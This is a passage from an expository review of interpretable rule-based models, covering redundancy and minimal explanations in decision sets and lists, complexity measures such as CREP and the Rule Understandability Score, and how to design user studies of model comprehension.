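A penalty on size discourages this second kind of model, because the single rule "if income is high, approve" makes the same decisions with one condition instead of four. The penalty does much less to shorten the long reasons for refusals in the first model, which has no unnecessary rules or conditions.

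### When is the matching rule a complete explanation?

Researchers who study formal explanation use logic to define what counts as a reason for a prediction. An *abductive explanation* is a set of a case's feature values that guarantees the prediction, whatever the other values are. It is minimal if dropping any feature would remove the guarantee. For the homeowner, income and home ownership together guarantee approval, but income alone also guarantees it, so the minimal explanation contains only income.

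In *On Trustworthy Rule-Based Models and Explanations*, Siala, Planes and Marques-Silva ask when a reader can take such an explanation straight from a decision set. For rules that test whether features have particular values, they prove two results:

- If a rule holds and no rule for another class can hold at the same time, its conditions guarantee the prediction.
- If, in addition, no rules for different classes overlap and the rule contains no redundant condition, its conditions are a minimal explanation.

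They distinguish two kinds of redundancy. A condition is *locally* redundant if the other conditions in its rule already imply it. For example, if only adults receive a salary, "older than 10" is redundant in a rule that also requires a salary. A condition is *globally* redundant if other rules for the same class cover the cases it excludes, as in the homeowner example.

The default class can make a condition unnecessary too. Take the rules "if *a* and not *b*, approve" and "if *b*, refuse", with approval as the default. An applicant without *b* gets approval whether or not she has *a*, so *a* is superfluous in the first rule even though the two rules never conflict. Guaranteeing a minimal explanation therefore requires a redundancy check that treats the default class as a rule.

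Siala and colleagues then examined models from widely used software. The data-mining toolkit Orange produced decision sets with an average of 175 rules and 405 conditions. At about 2.3 conditions each, the rules look easy to read one at a time, but about half of all pairs of rules for different classes could apply to the same case. The same was true of 99% of such pairs in Boomer, a program that deliberately combines many overlapping rules to improve accuracy.

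Paths in a decision tree never conflict, but redundant conditions were common. The researchers found globally redundant conditions in 175 of 196 classification trees from scikit-learn, a popular machine learning library, and their check ran out of time on 21. In the affected trees, an average of 33% of the conditions were globally redundant. Redundancy was less common in trees from software that searches for an optimal tree, where 135 of 177 had such conditions, with an average of 10%. Orange's decision sets had hardly any redundant conditions. A designer who wants the displayed rule to be a minimal explanation therefore faces different problems with different model forms, and these problems can't be identified from rule count or rule length.

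Siala and colleagues counted conflicts in possible cases as well as in the data, and their automatic checks excluded only contradictions within a single feature, such as a length that is both 17 and above 30. Many of the conflicts may therefore involve combinations of features that no real person has.

They also applied the test to anchors, the rules that Ribeiro and colleagues use to explain single predictions of a complex model. Depending on the dataset and model, 0.25% to 9.4% of pairs of anchors for different predictions could apply to the same case. Someone who collects anchors to learn how a model behaves may therefore find two that give opposite answers for the same case.

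### How hard is it to find a short explanation?

Ordyniak, Paesani and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Decisions in ML Models*, study how much computation different explanations require. For a decision tree, an algorithm can find a minimal abductive explanation quickly. It starts with all the features of the case and removes one at a time, putting a feature back if the leaves that the case could then reach don't all have the same class. No feature can be removed from the resulting explanation, though a different order of removal might produce a shorter one. Finding the shortest explanation is NP-hard even for trees.

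This check is difficult for a decision set. Suppose that every rule leads to approval and the default is refusal. The rules together may cover every conceivable applicant, in which case the complete explanation for any approval is that the bank approves everyone. Confirming this by brute force means checking every combination of features, and the number of combinations doubles with each yes-or-no feature. Ordyniak and colleagues show that finding a minimal explanation remains hard in general even if no rule has more than three conditions.

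The problem becomes tractable when the number of rules is small. In the technical sense they use, the time needed may grow very fast with the number of rules, but only moderately with everything else. This gives rule count an advantage over rule length as a measure, though mainly in theory. Their proof limits the complexity of the model with a quantity of at most

3 × 2^(3 × number of rules),

which is already above 200 billion for 12 rules.

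The roles change for *contrastive* explanations, which identify features that would have to change for the prediction to change. A refused applicant who asks what she should do differently wants one of these. For a single tree, an algorithm can find the smallest such change quickly. For sets and lists, finding it is hard in general, but Ordyniak and colleagues give an algorithm that takes time proportional to

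aᵏ × (size of the model)²,

where *a* is the number of conditions in the longest rule and *k* is the largest number of features the applicant is willing to change.

The algorithm chooses a rule for the desired class and makes the changes that satisfy it. If an earlier rule still gives the old class, the algorithm tries changing each of that rule's features. It therefore has at most *a* options at each step, where *a* is the maximum number of conditions in a rule, and takes at most *k* steps, where *k* is the maximum number of changes. With two changes, *aᵏ* is nine for rules of three conditions and 100 for rules of ten. Rule length therefore greatly affects how hard it is to find these changes, but limiting it does not make abductive explanations easy to find.

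In this analysis, decision sets were no easier to explain than decision lists, even though the sets it covered had rules for only one class and so never produced ties. This is surprising given the argument that sets are easier because each rule applies independently. Independence helps a reader see that a particular rule is sufficient, but not that the rules together leave no gaps.

The theorems describe how computation grows for the most difficult models, and they give little indication of how much a set with seven rules needs. Siala and colleagues' program took only about ten seconds on average to find every redundant condition, even for Orange's much larger sets. A bank could run such a program and give applicants the simplified reason. Neither group tested people, so it is still unknown how often readers mistake a redundant condition for an important one.

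### Weighting conditions by how many cases need them

Some researchers have tried to replace simple counts with better measures. *Why Do Tree Ensemble Approximators Not Outperform the Recursive-Rule eXtraction Algorithm?* (2024) proposes CREP, short for "Complexity of Rules with Empirical Probability", to compare trees, sets and lists on one scale. Its formula is

CREP = Σ nᵣ × cov(r),

where nᵣ is the number of conditions for rule *r* and cov(r) is the share of the training data that the rule covers. In a list, nᵣ includes the conditions of all earlier rules. In a decision set, each rule has only its own conditions, but the default class has the conditions of every rule. A long rule for a rare case therefore adds little to the total.

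An invented group of 100 loan applicants shows how this works. Of these, 45 satisfy the income rule and 30 satisfy the savings rule, including 20 who satisfy both. The other 45 get a refusal, 20 of them because of a past default. For the list with the income rule first, CREP is

(45 × 2 + 10 × 3 + 45 × 3) / 100 = 2.55.

For the rewritten list that starts with savings, it is

(30 × 1 + 20 × 2 + 25 × 3 + 25 × 3) / 100 = 2.20.

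Both lists contain three conditions and make the same decisions, so counting conditions does not distinguish them. CREP correctly gives a better score to the list in which more applicants get an early answer. For a tree, CREP equals the average number of tests per case, a measure Piltaver and colleagues had already proposed.

The measure works less well for decision sets. The paper describes CREP as the expected number of conditions, but overlapping rules count some people twice. For the loan set, the formula gives

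(45 × 2 + 30 × 1 + 45 × 3) / 100 = 2.55,

although the three groups add up to 120 people. If the 20 applicants who satisfy both rules counted only once, under the shorter savings rule, the result would be 2.15. The set would then score better than the rewritten list instead of worse.

For a default prediction, CREP also counts every condition in every rule, although a reader can dismiss a rule after finding one condition that fails. With the rules "*a* and *b*", "*c* and *d*", and "*e* and *f*", it counts six conditions for a refusal, but three failed conditions, one from each rule, can explain it.

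The 2024 paper includes a second version, macro CREP, which averages the scores for each class and is meant to keep common classes from dominating the result. But the printed formula measures coverage as a share of all the data, so the average equals the original score divided by the number of classes. To give rare classes more weight, the formula would have to measure coverage within each class.

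The evidence for CREP comes from experiments on ten datasets, without human participants. RuleCOSI+, a method that produces decision lists, had the fewest rules on many datasets but relatively high CREP values. The researchers inspected examples from two datasets, judged its lists hard to interpret, and concluded that CREP is an appropriate measure because its values matched their judgement. They objected partly that the last class in such a list means only "none of the above", which the accumulated count penalises by design. They also objected that the lists mix categories with numerical cut-offs, such as a credit amount of 10,841.5. CREP does not capture this because it treats every condition alike.

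### The Rule Understandability Score

Murali Krishnan and Hougen (2026), in *SR4-Fit*, combine several properties into one number. Their method learns a weighted sum of rules and original features, and they use it to predict elections to the US House of Representatives. To compare it with other models, they introduce the Rule Understandability Score:

RUS = (stability + (1 − scaled rule count) + (1 − scaled conditions per rule)) / 3.

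Stability is the same measure of shared rules as in MOSS. The scaling sets the lowest value among the compared models to 0 and the highest to 1. Murali Krishnan and Hougen leave accuracy out of this score so that they can plot understandability against accuracy. They also report an "enhanced interpretability score" that adds accuracy as a fourth part, so a model can score as more interpretable just by predicting better.

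Because of the scaling, a model's score depends on which other models it is compared with. Suppose model A has 10 rules with five conditions each, model B has 20 rules with two conditions each, and they are equally stable. If a third model has 1,000 rules with five conditions each, the difference between 10 and 20 rules becomes negligible and B wins easily. If the third model instead has 15 rules with 22 conditions each, the difference between two and five conditions shrinks and A wins.

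The averages for the election data also contain a strange result:

| Model | RUS, predicting the winner | RUS, predicting vote shares |
|---|---|---|
| SR4-Fit | 0.70 | 0.94 |
| RuleFit | 0.63 | 0.91 |
| Random forest | 0.49 | 0.08 |
| Single decision tree | 0.25 | 0.60 |

When the task was to predict the winner, a random forest, which combines the predictions of many trees, scored almost twice as high for interpretability as a single tree. Murali Krishnan and Hougen explain that the forest had the shortest rules of the four models, about two conditions each, which partly made up for its other weaknesses. The overall score is an average of three scores, so short rules can compensate for an unmanageable number of them. But a person can work out a single tree's prediction by following one path, whereas a forest requires following a path through every tree and then combining the results.

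Because the understandability score includes stability, two identical sets of rules could receive different scores if different algorithms produced them. Yet a reader normally sees one model, and how easily she can use it does not depend on what the algorithm would have produced from other data. Stability is still a good reason to trust that a rule reflects a real pattern. The evaluation used 15 datasets with 30 training runs each, and Murali Krishnan and Hougen describe no test in which people used or rated the models.

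### Structure that people judge easier to understand

In *Unpacking Interpretability*, Pegler, Jäkel and colleagues (2026) tested their measures on people, but with packing problems instead of rule models. The task is to put items of different sizes into bins of limited capacity so that the total size of the packed items is as large as possible. Such a problem can have many equally good solutions. Participants first solved seven problems, then chose the solution that was easier to understand from each of 25 pairs.

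Both solutions in a pair had the same number of items and bins and packed the same total, so differences in quality or overall problem size could not explain the choices. The researchers measured three other properties:

- how far the solution departs from a simple method that fills the largest bins first, always with the largest item that fits;
- how complicated the contents of each bin are, given the number of items, their relative sizes and the empty space;
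- how far the display departs from an order by size.

They refined the measures in a first study, then registered their hypotheses and tested them on 73 new people. All three properties predicted the choices. An increase of one standard deviation reduced the odds of choosing a solution by 31% for the disorder of the display, 27% for distance from the simple method, and 21% for complicated contents. A fourth measure, how closely the pattern on the screen resembled a diagonal line, made no reliable difference.

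The three properties and the diagonal measure explained only about 8% of the variation in choices. Pegler and colleagues suggest that much more remains to be discovered, because 64 of the 73 participants (88%) were consistent across three linked comparisons. They did not, for example, prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. But someone answering at random would also pass this test three times out of four, so the consistency rate is weak evidence about how much of the remaining variation is systematic.

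Applying these findings to rules requires inference. A rule model also has a display order, which a designer can improve by sorting rules or aligning features in columns, as Yuan and colleagues did. The counterpart of the simple packing method might be a sequence of checks that a loan officer would make anyway. Both properties can vary between models with the same number of rules and conditions, so a measure that includes them could distinguish models that a count cannot.

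Pegler and colleagues propose using such properties to choose among equally good solutions, which would not reduce quality. A rule learner could do the same when several models predict about equally well. However, the participants only judged which packing was easier to understand, and never answered questions about it. Only one of the three properties, distance from the simple method, affected how long they took to choose. Before a designer adds such a property to a learning algorithm, an experiment would have to show that it helps people use rules correctly as well as making the rules look easier.

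## How should a study with lay participants use rule models?

### Participants

The choice of participants should depend on who will read the model. If a bank wants to send rules to the people it refuses, it needs a study of the general public. The data-mining students in the 2016 user study already knew what "else if" means. Their mistakes show that decision lists can confuse trained readers, but we can't tell from them how many untrained readers could use decision lists or decision sets. Claims about the use of rules in medicine or lending need to be tested with professionals, whose knowledge affects which rules they accept. Crowdworkers are cheap enough for large samples, but professionals are hard to recruit. The lending study that compared four forms of one model had only 14 people from finance or risk.

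Screening can make even a large sample unrepresentative. In the Mechanical Turk experiments of Lage and colleagues, the practice questions removed 59% of recruits, so the results describe people who could already handle the logic. The researchers explain that they designed the tasks for expert users, who would normally get more training than an online session allows. This defence is reasonable for a hospital system whose staff will be trained, but weaker for explanations given to refused applicants, who get no training. If the recruits who passed the practice questions answered 90% of yes-or-no questions correctly and the others could only guess, the average over all recruits would be about 66%.

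Lage and colleagues also wanted to remove people who were rushing through to get paid. Practice questions about logic cannot separate these people from those who tried and failed. A question that requires attention but no logic, such as which word appeared in the instructions, could identify careless participants. The experimenter could then exclude them and report results for everyone else, both with and without those who failed the logic questions.

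When each group sees a different form of model, a study should screen participants before assigning them to groups. If people are screened by practising on the form they will use, more of them fail on the harder form, and those who remain are better at logic than the other group. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, avoided this by assigning people to groups only after excluding anyone who failed a comprehension check twice.

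Teaching the rules first may reduce the number of participants who fail. In *Editable XAI* (explainable AI), Chen, Bai and colleagues (2026) spent five minutes introducing decision rules and their system, then gave a short screening task to check that participants understood. The 43 participants came from 18 university subjects, including psychology, business and medicine, and took part in an online call of about an hour. For each of three topics, the researchers explained the features and an example rule, and participants then predicted the system's decision in 20 cases.

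Participants in this study made each prediction first without the rules and then with them, so part of any improvement could come from seeing the case twice. They also saw the system's decision and the true answer after each case, which could teach them how the system tends to decide even if they ignored the rules. Comparing them with a group that made both predictions without rules would show how much of the improvement the rules caused.

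### Materials

Invented topics such as alien diets stop participants from relying on common sense, but also from noticing that a rule is wrong. Participants know nothing about aliens, so they have no reason to object to a rule that gives grains to a coughing one. Yet finding such errors is a major reason for wanting readable models. Lage and colleagues cite a pneumonia model that linked asthma with a lower risk of death. The records showed this link because doctors had treated patients with asthma more aggressively. A reader with medical knowledge can see the danger, but not if the experimenter has replaced "asthma" with a made-up word.

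When the topic is familiar, participants can object to a rule, but it may be unclear whether they are right. One participant in the study by Chen and colleagues complained that extra bedrooms led to a low house price "when logically it should be high". The rule may have been sound, because a house with more bedrooms and the same living area has smaller rooms. To score error-finding fairly, an experimenter has to plant the errors and make sure every participant knows enough to find them.

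Chen and colleagues supplied that knowledge themselves. They split the data for each topic into two parts with different patterns, gave participants a "guideline" rule learned from one part, and trained the system on the other. This gave all participants the same background and deliberately made the system differ from the guideline. The same method would work for an invented subject. Participants could read a short policy, then look at a model and try to find the one place where it violates the policy.

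Handwritten rules let the experimenter control each question. In the Harvard experiments, every question required all three facts about the alien, and changing a fact in a counterfactual question always led to a different line. Learned decision sets are less orderly, so answers to these questions can't show how well people would cope with a learned set. Yuan and colleagues took an intermediate approach, learning rules from diabetes records and then renaming the features. However, two learned models of different sizes usually also differ in their features and predictions, which makes the effect of size hard to isolate.

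Layout can also distort a comparison. In pilot studies, Lage and colleagues found that the colours, the position of the boxes on the screen, the order of condition and conclusion, and the use of paragraphs instead of rules all affected speed and accuracy. A comparison of sets with lists should therefore use the same colours, spacing and alignment for both.

### Can one task stand in for the others?

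An experimenter can ask people to predict a model's decision, verify a proposed decision, say whether a change to the case would alter the decision, describe everyone in a class, or find an error in the model. Lage and colleagues suggest that future studies of simulatability may need only prediction, because it is the easiest task and the kinds of complexity ranked in the same order across the three tasks they used. That agreement is not surprising, because verifying a decision and judging the effect of a change both start with a prediction, but describing a class and finding an error require more than prediction.

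The experiment by Baer and colleagues shows how far predicting and describing can diverge. They recruited 200 people with university degrees through Prolific and showed them time series, drawn as jagged lines with one stretch highlighted. A simulated AI put a line in class A if it had a certain kind of peak and in class B if it had a valley. Participants had to infer this rule from 20 practice cases with feedback. They then predicted the class of 20 new lines without feedback. The highlighting marked the stretch that decided the class more accurately for some groups of participants than for others.

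In the group with fully correct highlighting, 23 of 51 people predicted at least 16 of the 20 cases correctly, which fewer than one in 100 would manage by guessing. When the researchers asked what pattern the AI used, only 12 of these 23 described the peaks or valleys, while nine described something else and two reported no pattern. Of the 14 people in this group who stated the rule correctly, only two had predicted fewer than 16 cases correctly.

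This was an exploratory analysis of a small group, and the data were time series. A person may recognise a shape but be unable to describe it, as Baer and colleagues acknowledge. Readers of a decision set, by contrast, can copy the words on the screen without understanding them. A study of rule models should therefore hide the model before asking for a description, or ask about a class that the model doesn't spell out, such as the refused applicants in the original loan set.

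### Apartment prices and unnoticed mistakes

It would be natural to expect that people who can predict a model will also notice its mistakes. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, tested this with linear models in four experiments with 3,800 people from Mechanical Turk. Participants estimated the prices of apartments in New York with the help of a model. One version of the model used two features:

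price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000.

The other version used these two features and six more, such as the number of bedrooms and the distance to the subway. Participants saw either the formula or only its result, which made four groups. Everyone saw all eight features of each apartment. The researchers chose apartments for which the two versions gave the same rounded price, so only the presentation of the model differed.

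In the first experiment, participants practised on ten apartments. For each of the next twelve, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and then estimated the price themselves. People who saw the two-feature formula guessed the model's predictions better than the other groups did. Those who saw the eight-feature formula did worst, worse even than people who saw no formula.

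Better guesses did not lead to better use of the model. On ordinary apartments, people who saw the two-feature formula did not follow its predictions more closely than people with the hidden eight-feature one. Participants would have done better, on average, by always adopting the model's price.

The last apartment was invented and had one bedroom, three bathrooms and 726 square feet. The two-feature formula gives it a price of $1,516,000, of which $700,000 comes from the second and third bathrooms. The model overvalues such an apartment because it ignores the ratio of bathrooms to bedrooms. The researchers measured how far people's own estimates differed from the model's price.

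| Experiment | Participants | Set-up | Effect of seeing the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | New York prices | Less correction (p = 0.003) |
| 2 | 750 | Prices divided by ten | Less correction (p < 0.001) |
| 3 | 1,000 | People estimated every price before they met the model | No significant difference (p = 0.85) |
| 4, no warning | 397 | People did not guess the model's prediction | Less correction (p < 0.001) |
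| 4, with warning | 403 | As above, plus a message that the apartment was unusual | No significant difference (p = 0.996) |

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that the numbers in the formula distracted people from the apartment's odd layout. In the first two experiments, people might also have stayed close to their own guess of the model's prediction, and those who knew the formula guessed higher. That cannot be the whole explanation, because the effect appeared again in the fourth experiment, where nobody made such a guess. The evidence that the warning removes the effect is less firm. For a second invented apartment, with three bathrooms in only 350 square feet, the difference between the groups was smaller with the warning but still in the same direction (p = 0.10).

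These results are a reason to measure directly how well participants find a model's errors. Experimenters also need to choose the order of tasks carefully, because people who had already estimated the apartments' prices themselves corrected the model equally well with and without the formula. It is unknown whether the same happens with rules, and the researchers suggest rule lists and classification for further work. Checking a rule's conditions might distract people as much as arithmetic does, or it might draw their attention to the unusual feature.

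### Accuracy, time and ratings

Instructions influence whether a difficulty shows up in accuracy or in response time. When Lage and colleagues set time limits in their pilots, accuracy fell sharply because people guessed as time ran out. In the main experiments, they asked participants to put accuracy first, and the effects of complexity appeared in response times. Researchers should choose one approach in advance and report both measures, since a study that asked for accuracy first and measured only accuracy could wrongly conclude that complexity makes no difference.

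Flat pay makes ratings harder to interpret. Lage and colleagues paid $3, which came to $12 an hour for someone who finished in 15 minutes and $6 for someone who took 30. Ratings that match response times may therefore reflect lost earnings as well as difficulty. Paying for time, with a bonus for correct answers, would reduce the effect of lost earnings on ratings. Flat pay may also have affected the apartment experiments, where people earned the same amount whether or not they caught the model's mistake.

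Ratings of understanding are even less reliable. In the study by Baer and colleagues, 59% of people with fully correct highlighting agreed that they understood how the AI worked. In the two groups with the least accurate highlighting, 40% and 37% agreed, although their average scores were 54% and 53%, close to guessing. The Harvard analysis compared each person's ratings with their own average, which can show which models felt harder. But a person who gives higher ratings than someone else doesn't necessarily understand more.

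### A design that crosses form with size

No experiment described so far varies both form and size while keeping the decisions the same. The loan policy can illustrate how to do this. The two models below make identical decisions, and each has four rules and seven conditions.

| Decision set | Decision list |
|---|---|
| If savings are high, approve. | If savings are high, approve; |
| If savings are not high and there is a past default, refuse. | else if income is high and there is a past default, refuse; |
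| If income is high and there is no past default, approve. | else if income is high and there is no past default, approve; |
| If savings are not high and income is not high, refuse. | else if savings are not high and income is not high, refuse. |

The set is the conflict-free version of the policy, so every rule in it is true when read alone. In the list, the second rule read alone is false for someone with high savings, a high income and a past default, because that person gets the loan under the first rule.

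To make larger versions, the experimenter can split every rule in two, one for applicants who own a home and one for those who do not. Each model then has eight rules and 22 conditions but makes the same decisions as before. Participants see one of the four versions, with invented words in place of "savings" and "income". They predict 12 cases, six approvals and six refusals, so that always giving the same answer scores 50%. Then, with the model hidden, they describe who gets refused.

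In a final block, participants see their model again with the real loan terms. For half of them, the experimenter reverses every test on past default, so that the model favours people who failed to repay. The number of rules and the way they overlap stay the same. All participants rate how convincing the model is and say whether any rule looks wrong. Responses to the unaltered models show how often people object to a correct rule.

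Different results would support different positions:

- If list readers do worse at both sizes, especially by including people with high savings among the refused, that supports Lakkaraju and colleagues' argument that rules are easier to understand when they do not depend on earlier ones.
- If the larger versions take longer or cause more mistakes in both forms, and form matters little at equal size, that supports designers who count rules and conditions.
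- If the gap between set and list widens in the larger versions, form and size both matter, and testing only small models would understate the difficulty of lists.
- If people find the larger versions more convincing but use them no better, that supports Fürnkranz and colleagues' distinction between plausibility and comprehensibility.

To support a claim that form or size makes no difference, researchers need to decide beforehand the largest difference they would ignore. Baer and colleagues chose ten percentage points, or two mistakes in 20 cases. If scores vary as much as they assumed when planning their study, 50 people per version would be enough to estimate the average effect of form or size to within about five points. The estimate of how much the gap between forms changes with size would be uncertain by about ten points, so testing the third result properly would take about four times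 as many people.

The design has two weaknesses. Because the decisions stay fixed, the larger versions are larger only because they contain redundancy, so the results would show the effect of longer text and not of a more complicated policy. Matching the sizes also removes a natural advantage of lists, since the shortest list for this policy has only three conditions. A fifth group could use that list. The experimenter should also repeat the comparison with several policies, so that the results do not depend on one awkward set of rules.

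### Decision sets or linear models?

Linear models have some advantages for lay participants. Most people can follow the statement that each bathroom adds $350,000, and Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues needed only one comprehension question, about how many features the model used. Numerical answers also carry more information than yes-or-no answers, because a guess $50,000 away from the model's price is better than one $500,000 away. A person who guesses at random between "approve" and "refuse" is right half the time.

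But when a participant gives the wrong number for a linear model, the experimenter can't tell why from the number alone. The participant may have misunderstood the model, multiplied incorrectly, or settled for a rough estimate. A wrong answer about a decision set is easier to trace, particularly if the experimenter chooses cases in which each likely misreading leads to a different answer. The experimenter can also vary more properties separately in a decision set than in a linear model, which has only features, weights and a constant.

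Decision sets are a better choice than linear models for studying how a model's structure affects understanding, provided that the rules either never conflict or come with a clear way to settle ties, and that the researchers account for people who can't follow the logic. Linear models suit questions about how far people adjust a numerical estimate after seeing advice. Results from one class may not hold for the other, but an experimenter could test this by repeating the apartment study with rules. One rule might predict a price above $1 million for any apartment with at least three bathrooms. The experimenter would then measure whether seeing that rule makes people more or less likely to object to the prediction when the apartment has only one bedroom.
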